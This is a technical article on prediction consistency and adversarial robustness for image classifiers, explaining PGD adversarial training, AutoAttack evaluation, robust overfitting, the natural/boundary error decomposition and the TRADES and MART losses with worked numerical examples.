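# Prediction consistency as a training objective for robust classifiers

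## Perturbation balls, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Prediction consistency is the degree to which a classifier gives the same answer to different versions of one input. Researchers who study adversarial robustness use it as a training objective. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail when someone alters a photograph too slightly for people to see. Researchers can reduce such failures by penalising the model during training whenever its predictions for nearby versions of an image disagree. They often combine this penalty with adversarial training, which means training on images that an attack has altered. How much the penalty adds depends on what counts as a small change, how the attack works and how researchers score the trained model.

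### Class probabilities and cross-entropy

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x, and computes a score for each of K possible classes. These scores, z_1 to z_K, are the logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability.

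A loss measures how wrong the model's probabilities are. The usual one is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. In the example, it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce the average loss over the training images.

Adding a constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, but multiplying every logit by ten raises the example's 0.67 to more than 0.9999 without changing the predicted class. A model's confidence can therefore increase greatly while its predictions stay the same, and some attacks fail for this reason.

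### The perturbation ball

The perturbation ball around x, or ε-ball, contains every input within distance ε of x. The shape of the ball depends on how one measures distance. If δ is the list of changes to the image, the common choices are:

- the ℓ∞ (l-infinity) norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image;
- the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary straight-line distance;
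- the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

Most of the experiments use the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255. An image file stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. So an ε of 8/255, about 0.031, is eight brightness levels on the original scale. The attacker may change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and may also change every other value in the image by up to eight levels.

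A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. Under the ℓ2 norm with ε = 0.5, another common setting, the attacker could change one value by about 127 levels and leave the rest unchanged, or change all of them by about 2.3 levels each. Neither ball contains the other, so training against one kind of change does not automatically protect against the other.

Three datasets of small labelled images recur throughout this literature. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship, with 10,000 set aside for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but a hundred classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels. These datasets are still the usual test bed. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*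 (2026) uses all three, with a default ε of 8/255.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid image inside the ball around a correctly classified image to which the model assigns a different class. A classifier is robust at x if it classifies x correctly and predicts the same class everywhere in the ball around x. Ordinary training does not produce robust classifiers. An undefended network listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.00% when an attacker may change each value by up to eight levels.

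### Standard adversarial training

The form of adversarial training against which later methods compare themselves comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They replaced the usual training loss with its worst value inside the ball:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the classifier, L is cross-entropy and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under the chosen norm. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ to keep the loss low under that change.

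Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network in reasonable time. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. The attack starts at a random point in the ball and repeats one step:

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L shows, for each value in the image, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. PGD keeps only the sign and moves every value by the same amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings the result back into the ball.

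For example, three values in an image might start at 120, 200 and 3 on the 0-to-255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and earlier steps might have moved them to 127, 197 and 1. If the gradient signs are plus, minus and minus, the next step gives 129, 195 and −1. The first value is now nine levels from its original, so the projection cuts it back to 128. The second is five levels away and stays at 195. The third is within eight levels of its original, but pixel values can't be negative, so it becomes 0. Under the ℓ2 norm, the projection instead shrinks every part of the change in proportion if the change as a whole exceeds the allowed length.

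After the last step, the attacked image is used in an ordinary training update with its correct label. The next time the image comes up, the attack starts over against the current model. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps per image on CIFAR-10, which requires roughly eight forward and backward passes instead of the one in ordinary training.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies training on the attacked image as if it were a fixed input, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better than PGD.

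PGD finds a point with high loss, but the loss may be higher elsewhere in the ball, so the conjecture is not a guarantee. Silva and Najafirad (2020) note in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* that the attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss, while a proof of robustness needs an upper bound.

### Augmentations and views

Training code also alters images to give the model more varied data, separately from any defense against attacks. An augmentation is a random change to a training image that should leave the label unchanged. The two standard augmentations for CIFAR images are the crop and the horizontal flip. The crop adds a border of four blank pixels around the image, then cuts a window of the original size from the result at a random position. The flip mirrors the image left to right half of the time. The window has 81 possible positions, so crop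 and flip together give 162 versions of one image, called views.

A view usually changes an image much more than any perturbation in the ball does. Shifting a photograph by a single pixel can change the values along sharp edges by a hundred levels, so two views of one image normally lie far outside each other's balls. Whether both views keep the label depends on the image. Assuming that they do is safe for a mirrored truck but less safe for a mirrored letter b, which can look like a d.

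Adversarial training augments the input before attacking it. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) write the loss as the worst cross-entropy at T(x) + δ, where T is a randomly drawn augmentation. Their method, Cons-AT, also penalises disagreement between predictions on the attacked versions of two augmented views of x.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

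Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. The attack has to be named because its failure on an image doesn't prove that the model is robust there. A stronger attack might succeed, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

The main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD (PGD-7) and 45.8% against twenty (PGD-20). Without adversarial training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images, so the training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

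More steps do not always make PGD a reliable test. Croce and Hein traced its failures to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss often stops rising after a few steps, however many more the attack runs. Cross-entropy fails when a model gives the correct class a probability very close to one, because the gradient of the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. This is a case of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are a poor guide for the attack and the model looks more robust than it is. On one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD far more effective.

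Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail.

- The first is a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- The second uses the same search with a different loss. It takes the gap between the logit of the correct class and that of a rival class, and divides it by a gap among the largest logits, so that scaling the logits has no effect.
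- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- The last, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients at all, which makes gradient masking useless against it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models and thirty points for eight. The accuracy of standard adversarial training fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but that of a 2019 model by Wang and Zhang fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. A PGD score alone therefore cannot show that a new training loss works, because the loss may make the model harder to attack with PGD without making it more robust.

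Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a defence could in time become tuned to it. The maintainers of the *RobustBench* leaderboard therefore also invite evaluations with adaptive attacks, each designed against a specific defence.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathers the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists for the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 8/255. Their mean accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.44%. The best reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, achieved this without a new training loss. They took a trained robust model that scored 73.71% and inserted operators that damp small variations in its internal features.

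The models in Bunzel's list date from 2024 or earlier, so a newer one may have passed this mark. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first instead. Both top-ranked models are WideResNet-94-16 networks, and they may be the same network with and without the added operators. The 2026 paper's AutoAttack evaluation left out FAB and used only a quarter of the test images. Its scores were about half a point above the leaderboard's, and differences of that size between papers mean little.

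Network size matters much more. Tack and colleagues mostly used PreAct-ResNet-18, an 18-layer network far smaller than the record holder. Scores on such a network are best compared with those of standard AT on the same network, and a score in the fifties doesn't mean the method is poor.

### Robust overfitting

Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. In ordinary training, researchers usually run a large network for as long as they can, because test accuracy keeps improving or at least does not suffer. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that longer adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on test images, an effect called robust overfitting. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack throughout training. It peaked at 56.8%, shortly after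 the schedule first cut the size of the training updates at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the adversarial loss on the training images kept improving.

The model saved at the peak is the best checkpoint, and the model at the end of training is the last checkpoint. Rice and colleagues found a gap between them on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and the much larger ImageNet. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, their results are:

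| Dataset | Norm and ε | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The finding upset several earlier comparisons. TRADES, a newer training method, had achieved a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and researchers had taken this as a clear advance on standard AT. Rice and colleagues showed that the TRADES figure came from an early checkpoint. Standard AT reached 42.3% when it was also stopped early, with the same architecture and attack, so most of the apparent advance had come from early stopping.

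Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score is a mild form of cheating because the test images then help select the model. Rice and colleagues checked how much this matters by holding back 1,000 training images and stopping when robust accuracy on them was highest. For an 18-layer network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set. Early stopping therefore works without the test set and takes little extra effort, so a new loss that raises robust accuracy only at the last checkpoint has not yet improved on it.

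## Being consistent and being correct

A consistency loss compares a model's predictions with each other, but robustness also requires them to be correct. A model can therefore be perfectly consistent and still have a high error rate. Whether consistency is worth training for depends on how much of a model's error under attack comes from predictions that change inside the perturbation ball, and how much was already present on unperturbed inputs.

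### Label consistency

Let F(x) be the class to which a model gives the highest probability for an input x. The model is label-consistent at x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

An input is stable for that model if it meets this condition and unstable otherwise. The condition does not include the correct class y. Robustness at x is stricter because it requires F(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball.

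Researchers have often used the same terms for consistency and correctness. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, grouped definitions of robustness by what they compare with the prediction for the altered input: the original prediction, the true class of the original input, or the true class of the altered input. Comparing with the original prediction tests label consistency. It detects mistakes only if the original prediction was right and the alteration leaves the true class unchanged. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, finds that researchers still confuse these definitions and attributes some apparently contradictory claims to that confusion.

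A classifier can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about most images. One that answers "cat" whatever the input is label-consistent at every image and for every ε, but on the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, it misclassifies 9,000 of the 10,000 images. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call such a model "trivially perturbation-robust" and say that it sacrifices usefulness. Its robust accuracy is 10%, because it classifies every cat image correctly and no attack can change its answer. The undefended network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0%.

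*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that only a constant classifier of real-valued inputs can be label-consistent everywhere, however small ε is. The prediction must switch somewhere on a straight line between an input that the model classifies as a cat and one that it classifies as a truck. Points just before and just after the switch are within ε of each other but get different labels. Training can at best keep these switches away from the images that the model is likely to receive.

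### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts. Theirs is the paper that introduced TRADES. The quantities are:

- natural error, the share of inputs with F(x) ≠ y;
- boundary error, the share of inputs with F(x) = y for which some x′ in the ball has F(x′) ≠ F(x);
- robust error, the share of inputs for which some x′ in the ball has F(x′) ≠ y.

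Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Boundary error takes its name from the decision boundary, the set of points where the prediction switches from one class to another. The three are related by

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The proof goes input by input. Suppose first that the model gets an input x wrong. The ball around x includes x itself, so it contains a wrongly classified point, and x adds to robust error. It also adds to natural error, but not to boundary error, which covers only inputs that the model gets right.

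Now suppose the model classifies x correctly, so F(x) = y. The model misclassifies a point x′ exactly when F(x′) ≠ F(x). If the ball contains such a point, x adds to both robust error and boundary error; otherwise it adds to neither. Every input therefore contributes equally to the two sides of the equation. Zhang and colleagues state the result for two classes, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives it for any number of classes.

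For example, a model might get 1,500 of 10,000 test images wrong before any attack. An attacker might be able to change the model's prediction on 3,500 of the 8,500 it gets right. Natural error is then 15%, boundary error is 35% and robust error is 50%.

The equation requires boundary error to count only correctly classified inputs, and some later papers omit this condition. *THAT* (Wu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes boundary risk as the probability that some point in the ball gets a different label from the original, yet keeps the equation. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) also defines boundary error as the probability that predictions change. Under that definition, the sum counts an image twice if the model gets it wrong and a small alteration can change the prediction. Suppose this is true of 900 of the 1,500 wrong images in the example. Then 44% of the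 images are unstable, and adding the natural error gives 59%, although the robust error is still 50%.

The sum can exceed 100%. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 without any defence and measured a natural error of 5.62%. They could change its prediction on every test image, including the ones it got wrong. Without the condition, its "robust error" would be 105.62%.

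Adding the shares of wrong and unstable inputs gives an upper bound on robust error, because the sum counts twice any input that is both. The bound is exact only if no such inputs exist. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) uses an inequality because some misclassified inputs also lie near the decision boundary. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, avoid the double counting by defining robust error as the share of inputs that are wrong, unstable or both.

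### Four kinds of image

The example's 10,000 images fall into four groups. The last column assumes a penalty that simply counts changes of class inside the ball.

| Clean prediction | Images | Adds to robust error? | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and stable | 5,000 | No | None |
| Right but unstable | 3,500 | Yes, as boundary error | Applies |
| Wrong and unstable | 900 | Yes, as natural error | Applies |
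| Wrong but stable | 600 | Yes, as natural error | None |

The penalty helps most with the 3,500 images that the model classifies correctly but unstably. If training makes the prediction for one of them stable without changing its clean prediction, robust error falls. For the 900 images classified incorrectly and unstably, the result depends on which class the model ends up predicting throughout the ball. If a truck misclassified as a ship is then classified as a ship everywhere in the ball, the penalty drops to zero but robust error stays the same. The penalty is already zero for the 600 images classified incorrectly but stably, so only a loss that uses their labels can correct them.

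A penalty that uses no labels can't separate the 3,500 unstable inputs that are classified correctly from the 900 that are misclassified. Zhang and colleagues accept this in their derivation by replacing boundary error with the share of all inputs that are unstable, which is at least as large. They then replace that share with a smooth quantity that gradient descent can reduce. In the example, the first replacement raises the target from 35% to 44%.

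Tao and colleagues provide the data to estimate these groups for real models. Besides clean and attacked accuracy, they measured accuracy on images that they had altered to help the model, using PGD to search the ball for a point that it would classify correctly. Subtracting one accuracy from another gives the following shares of the CIFAR-10 test set for their 18-layer networks with ε = 8/255:

| | No defence | Standard AT | TRADES |
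|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the attack failed | 0.00% | 51.98% | 53.32% |
| Right, but the attack succeeded | 94.38% | 32.10% | 27.73% |
| Wrong, but a small alteration corrected it | 5.62% | 12.84% | 14.12% |
| Wrong, and no correction found | 0.00% | 3.08% | 4.83% |

These are estimates, since PGD can miss alterations that exist. The bottom row may also include unstable images whose prediction can move only from one wrong class to another. Even so, about four in five of the standard AT model's mistakes were unstable. TRADES had 4.4 points less boundary error than standard AT but 3.0 points more natural error, so its robust accuracy was only 1.3 points higher.

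Making wrong predictions stable leaves robust error unchanged, but it makes a model's mistakes harder to hide by altering the inputs. Tao and colleagues were concerned that someone could alter the images in a safety evaluation so that a poor model passed.

Stability can also lower accuracy if nobody chooses the alteration to cause errors. Liu derives a formula for a given perturbation, assuming that the data and the model's predictions are both spread evenly over the classes. If A is clean accuracy and S is the share of predictions that stay the same, then accuracy on the altered inputs is

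A·S + (1 − A)·(1 − S)

With A = 40%, raising S from 50% to 90% lowers this accuracy from 50% to 42%, because fewer wrong predictions change into right ones. Liu states the formula for any number of classes, but a wrong prediction that changes is certain to become right only when there are two classes. A two-class model with 40% accuracy is worse than guessing, so this drop has little practical importance. It also can't happen under a worst-case attack, since an attacker gains nothing by correcting a mistake.

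### The argument for consistency as an objective

The case for training on consistency begins with the claim that robustness requires stability. If the true class is the same throughout a ball around x, a model that classifies every point in the ball correctly also gives the same prediction throughout. Stability alone is not enough for robustness, because a constant classifier is stable but wrong on every input from another class. Under the same assumption about the true class, though, a model that is stable across the ball and correct at x is correct throughout the ball.

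One can measure stability without labels, because checking whether F(x′) equals F(x) requires only the model and the input. Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled data can therefore improve the estimate of their consistency term, and Ashtiani and colleagues make the same point about the share of unstable inputs.

Instability is harder to measure than ordinary error. Given a label, a single run of the model shows whether it gets x wrong, but showing that x is stable requires ruling out a different prediction at every other point in the ball. Measured instability, like measured robust error, is therefore only a lower bound on the true value.

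The share of unstable inputs doesn't determine boundary error either. Two models could each misclassify 15% of images and be unstable on 40%, yet the first would have a robust error of 40% if all its mistakes were unstable, and the second 55% if all its mistakes were stable. Ashtiani and colleagues prove more generally that knowing the exact error rate and unstable share of every classifier in a set may not be enough to identify the most robust one. One also needs to know how many inputs are both misclassified and unstable, which requires labels.

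The remaining premise is that one can train for accuracy separately. Cross-entropy on clean images reduces natural error, and a consistency penalty reduces instability. TRADES adds the two, with a weight on the penalty. If natural error and boundary error both fall, robust error must fall too.

However, nothing in the argument guarantees that both will fall. The two terms are separate in the loss, but one network with one set of parameters has to satisfy them, and an update that improves one can make the other worse. A large enough weight on consistency favours something close to the constant classifier. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with PGD-20. Converted from their accuracies, the errors were:

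| Weight on consistency | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.69% | 64.78% | 73.47% |
| 1 | 12.99% | 42.33% | 55.32% |
| 4 | 17.10% | 32.65% | 49.75% |
| 5 | 18.28% | 31.08% | 49.36% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced boundary error by 22 points and increased natural error by about four points. Raising it from 4 to 5 reduced boundary error by 1.57 points but increased natural error by 1.18, which cancelled three quarters of the gain. How strongly the two terms conflict depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, natural error rose only from 0.59% to 0.84% over the whole range of weights.

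In some constructed problems, no training method can avoid a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which each input is a number between 0 and 1 and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier has no natural error but 100% robust error, while a constant classifier has 50% of each. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) gives another example, where any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Ordinary image datasets may not force this trade-off. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the standard test sets contain few very similar images with different labels, too few to rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. If so, at least part of the trade-off seen on CIFAR-10 comes from how researchers train networks.

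Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, tested whether the classification and consistency losses conflict during training. They combined cross-entropy on clean and attacked images with a penalty on the distance between the network's internal features for the two, then compared the direction in which each loss would move the parameters. These directions were opposite for over 40% of the parameters, and their overall similarity stayed near zero. Two unrelated directions would disagree on about half of the parameters, so the measurements suggest that reducing one loss did little to reduce the other, rather than constantly increasing it.

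Waseda and colleagues then changed the penalty so that it moved the attacked features towards the clean ones but not the reverse. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, this raised the similarity from 0.06 to 0.68, but clean accuracy fell from 82.93% to 82.47% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.50% to 45.21%. The same change helped when clean and attacked images had separate normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network using statistics from each batch of images. Clean accuracy then rose from 84.35% to 85.51%, and AutoAttack accuracy from 47.96% to 49.30%. Opposing gradients can therefore explain only part of the accuracy lost when a network is trained for consistency.

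## Measuring disagreement between two predictions

A penalty that counts changes of class can't guide training, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A tiny change to one parameter might turn 0.7 into 0.699, but the first class still has the highest probability, so the count stays the same. The count changes only where two classes tie for the highest probability, and it has no gradient there because it jumps. Researchers therefore train for distributional consistency, which means that each class's probability is similar across the points they compare.

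Predictions with the same label can have quite different distributions, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which both favour the first class. With two classes, (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are almost the same distribution but give different labels. If the model is confident, however, a small enough difference rules out a change of label. The nearest prediction to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in which another class ties with the first is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The squared differences between these two add up to 0.125, so any prediction with a smaller total squared difference from the original has the same label.

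### Four measures

Let p and q be the probabilities that a model gives for two versions of one input, and z and z′ the logits behind them. Consistency losses mostly use one of four measures:

- the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i);
- the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q;
- the squared distance between probabilities, Σ (p_i − q_i)²;
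- the squared distance between logits, Σ (z_i − z′_i)².

With p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the first class contributes 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) = 0.236 to the KL divergence, the second contributes 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) = −0.139, and the third contributes nothing. The sum is 0.097. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it is zero only if p and q are identical. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes KL as the number of extra bits needed to encode samples from p with a code designed for q. That holds for base-2 logarithms, which give 0.14 bits here instead of 0.097.

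Swapping the two predictions changes the KL divergence, with KL(q‖p) = 0.109. The JS divergence uses the average m = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and is 0.025 in either order. The table adds two cases in which the model is confident of one class for p and equally confident of the other for q. Its last row uses the logarithms of the probabilities as the logits.

| Measure | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.9999, 0.0001) and (0.0001, 0.9999) |
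|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 0.097 | 4.50 | 9.21 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.109 | 4.50 | 9.21 |
| JS | 0.025 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Squared distance, probabilities | 0.08 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| Squared distance, logits | 0.59 | 42.2 | 169.7 |

JS can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, and the squared distance between probabilities can't exceed 2. KL has no upper limit and keeps growing as q assigns less probability to a class that is likely under p.

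The measures also differ in how strongly they correct a large disagreement. In the middle column, the gradient with respect to each logit behind q has size 0.98 for KL, 0.039 for the squared distance between probabilities, and 0.023 for JS. The last two are small because softmax probabilities barely change with the logits when one class has nearly all the probability, so these measures only weakly correct a model that is confidently inconsistent.

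The distance between logits can change even when the probabilities do not. Adding 1 to every logit behind q leaves q unchanged but raises the distance in the first column from 0.59 to 4.31. A penalty on this distance therefore also pushes the two sets of logits toward the same average. Tack and colleagues later compared KL, JS and squared distance inside Cons-AT.

### The TRADES loss

TRADES trains for accuracy with cross-entropy on the clean image and for consistency with KL. Its loss for one image is

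−log p_y(x) + β · max over x′ in the ball of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

where p(x) is the list of probabilities at x, y is the correct class and β is the weight on consistency. The KL term replaces the boundary error of the earlier decomposition with something that gradient descent can reduce. One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Compute the probabilities p for the clean image x.
2. Add random noise to x, with a standard deviation of 0.001, or about a quarter of a brightness level.
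3. Take ten PGD steps of size 0.007. Each step moves every value in the direction that raises the KL divergence from p, then projects the image back into the ball of radius 0.031.
4. Compute the probabilities q at the resulting image x′, and update the parameters to reduce −log p_y + β · KL(p‖q).

The noise in the second step is necessary because the two predictions are identical at x. KL is therefore at its minimum there and its gradient is zero, so without noise the attack would have no direction to follow. Standard AT doesn't have this problem, because the cross-entropy with the correct label usually has a nonzero gradient at x.

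Zhang and colleagues describe the penalty as a cross-entropy between the two predictions, and later papers as KL. The cross-entropy −Σ p_i log q_i equals KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, a measure of how spread out p is. Because p is fixed during the attack, the attack finds the same points with either version. In the parameter update, however, the cross-entropy version also pushes the model to make p more confident.

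Suppose the first class in the running example is correct and β is 6, a value Zhang and colleagues often used. The cross-entropy on the clean image is 0.357 and the penalty is 6 × 0.097 = 0.581, for a total loss of 0.938. Standard adversarial training does not use the clean prediction, and its loss at the same attacked image is −log 0.5 = 0.693.

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under PGD-20. With β = 6, it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. Standard AT reached 87.30% and 47.04% in the same paper, so TRADES with β = 1 was ahead on both measures. Rice and colleagues found that stopping standard AT early removes most of the advantage in robust accuracy that TRADES has at β = 6.

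### How the gradients differ

For standard AT, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the attacked image is q − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the TRADES penalty, it is β(q − p), with the clean prediction p in place of the label. The standard AT gradient approaches zero only as the model becomes certain of the correct class under attack, but the TRADES gradient is zero once q matches p, even if p gives the correct class a probability of only 0.7.

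TRADES also changes the clean prediction. The cross-entropy term contributes p − y there, and the penalty contributes β · p_i (log(p_i / q_i) − KL(p‖q)) for class i. With the first class correct and β = 6, the gradients are:

| Gradient at | Standard AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (−1.2, 1.2, 0) |
| Clean image | none | (0.71, −0.75, 0.04) |

An update moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. At the attacked image, both methods raise the correct class's logit and lower the second class's. At the clean image, TRADES lowers the correct class's logit, because the penalty pulls the clean prediction towards the attacked one and outweighs the cross-entropy. In this example, this happens when β is above about 1.8. A large β can therefore reduce a model's confidence on a clean image that it classifies correctly, which is one way the penalty can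 lower clean accuracy.

The TRADES attack does not use the label, and this matters most when the model is wrong. Suppose that the second class is correct. The clean prediction gives it a probability of only 0.2, and the attack, which looks for any large change in the prediction, has raised this to 0.4. The gradient of TRADES at the attacked image is still (−1.2, 1.2, 0), so the update raises the probability of the wrong class and lowers that of the correct one. Standard AT would do the reverse. At the clean image, however, both parts of the TRADES loss raise the probability of the correct class. The penalty does so only because it draws the two predictions together, while the cross-entropy does so because it uses the label.

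### Misclassified images and MART

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) found that a consistency penalty helped more on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, although the example might suggest leaving misclassified images out of the penalty. They criticized TRADES and similar methods for treating the two groups alike.

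They first trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with standard AT. It misclassified 13% of the training images. They set these images aside as one group, chose an equally large group of correctly classified ones, and retrained the network several times with a different treatment for one group each time:

- Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during training lowered the final robust accuracy drastically. Doing the same with the correctly classified group lowered it only slightly.
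- A one-step attack on the misclassified images, in place of ten steps of PGD, made almost no difference. On the correctly classified images, it tended to reduce robustness.
- Adding a KL penalty to the loss for the misclassified images raised robust accuracy considerably. The same penalty on the correctly classified group also helped, but less.

Part of the explanation is that when the model classifies an image correctly, a consistent prediction is also a correct one, so a loss on the label at x′ already covers both. For a misclassified image, the label alone may be too hard a target, since the model gets it wrong even without an attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that stabilising the prediction helps in this case.

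Their method, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), uses the loss

BCE(q, y) + λ · KL(p‖q) · (1 − p_y)

where λ is a weight and q comes from an ordinary PGD attack on cross-entropy. BCE, their "boosted" cross-entropy, adds a second term to the usual one: −log q_y − log(1 − q_k), where k is the most likely wrong class. The factor 1 − p_y makes the penalty larger when the model gives the correct class little probability on the clean image. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) it is 0.3 if the first class is correct and 0.8 if the second is. A misclassified image therefore gets more pressure towards consistency, not less, but the boosted cross-entropy also pushes its attacked prediction towards the correct label. TRADES has no such term at the attacked image.

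The CW attack runs PGD on the difference between the correct class's logit and a rival class's logit.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20, best checkpoint | PGD-20, last checkpoint | CW, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% |

MART was 2.2 points ahead of TRADES under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint and 4.2 points ahead at the last, after robust overfitting had set in. In tests on an 18-layer network, the KL term was the part that reduced overfitting, and removing either that term or the factor 1 − p_y lowered robust accuracy. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy also lowered it, so the advantage in the table isn't due to the consistency penalty alone. These figures come from PGD and CW attacks, not the stricter AutoAttack.

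Wang and colleagues also tried replacing their attack on cross-entropy with a PGD attack on KL, as in TRADES, and found no benefit, so the attack used with a consistency loss need not maximise that loss.

### KL with many classes

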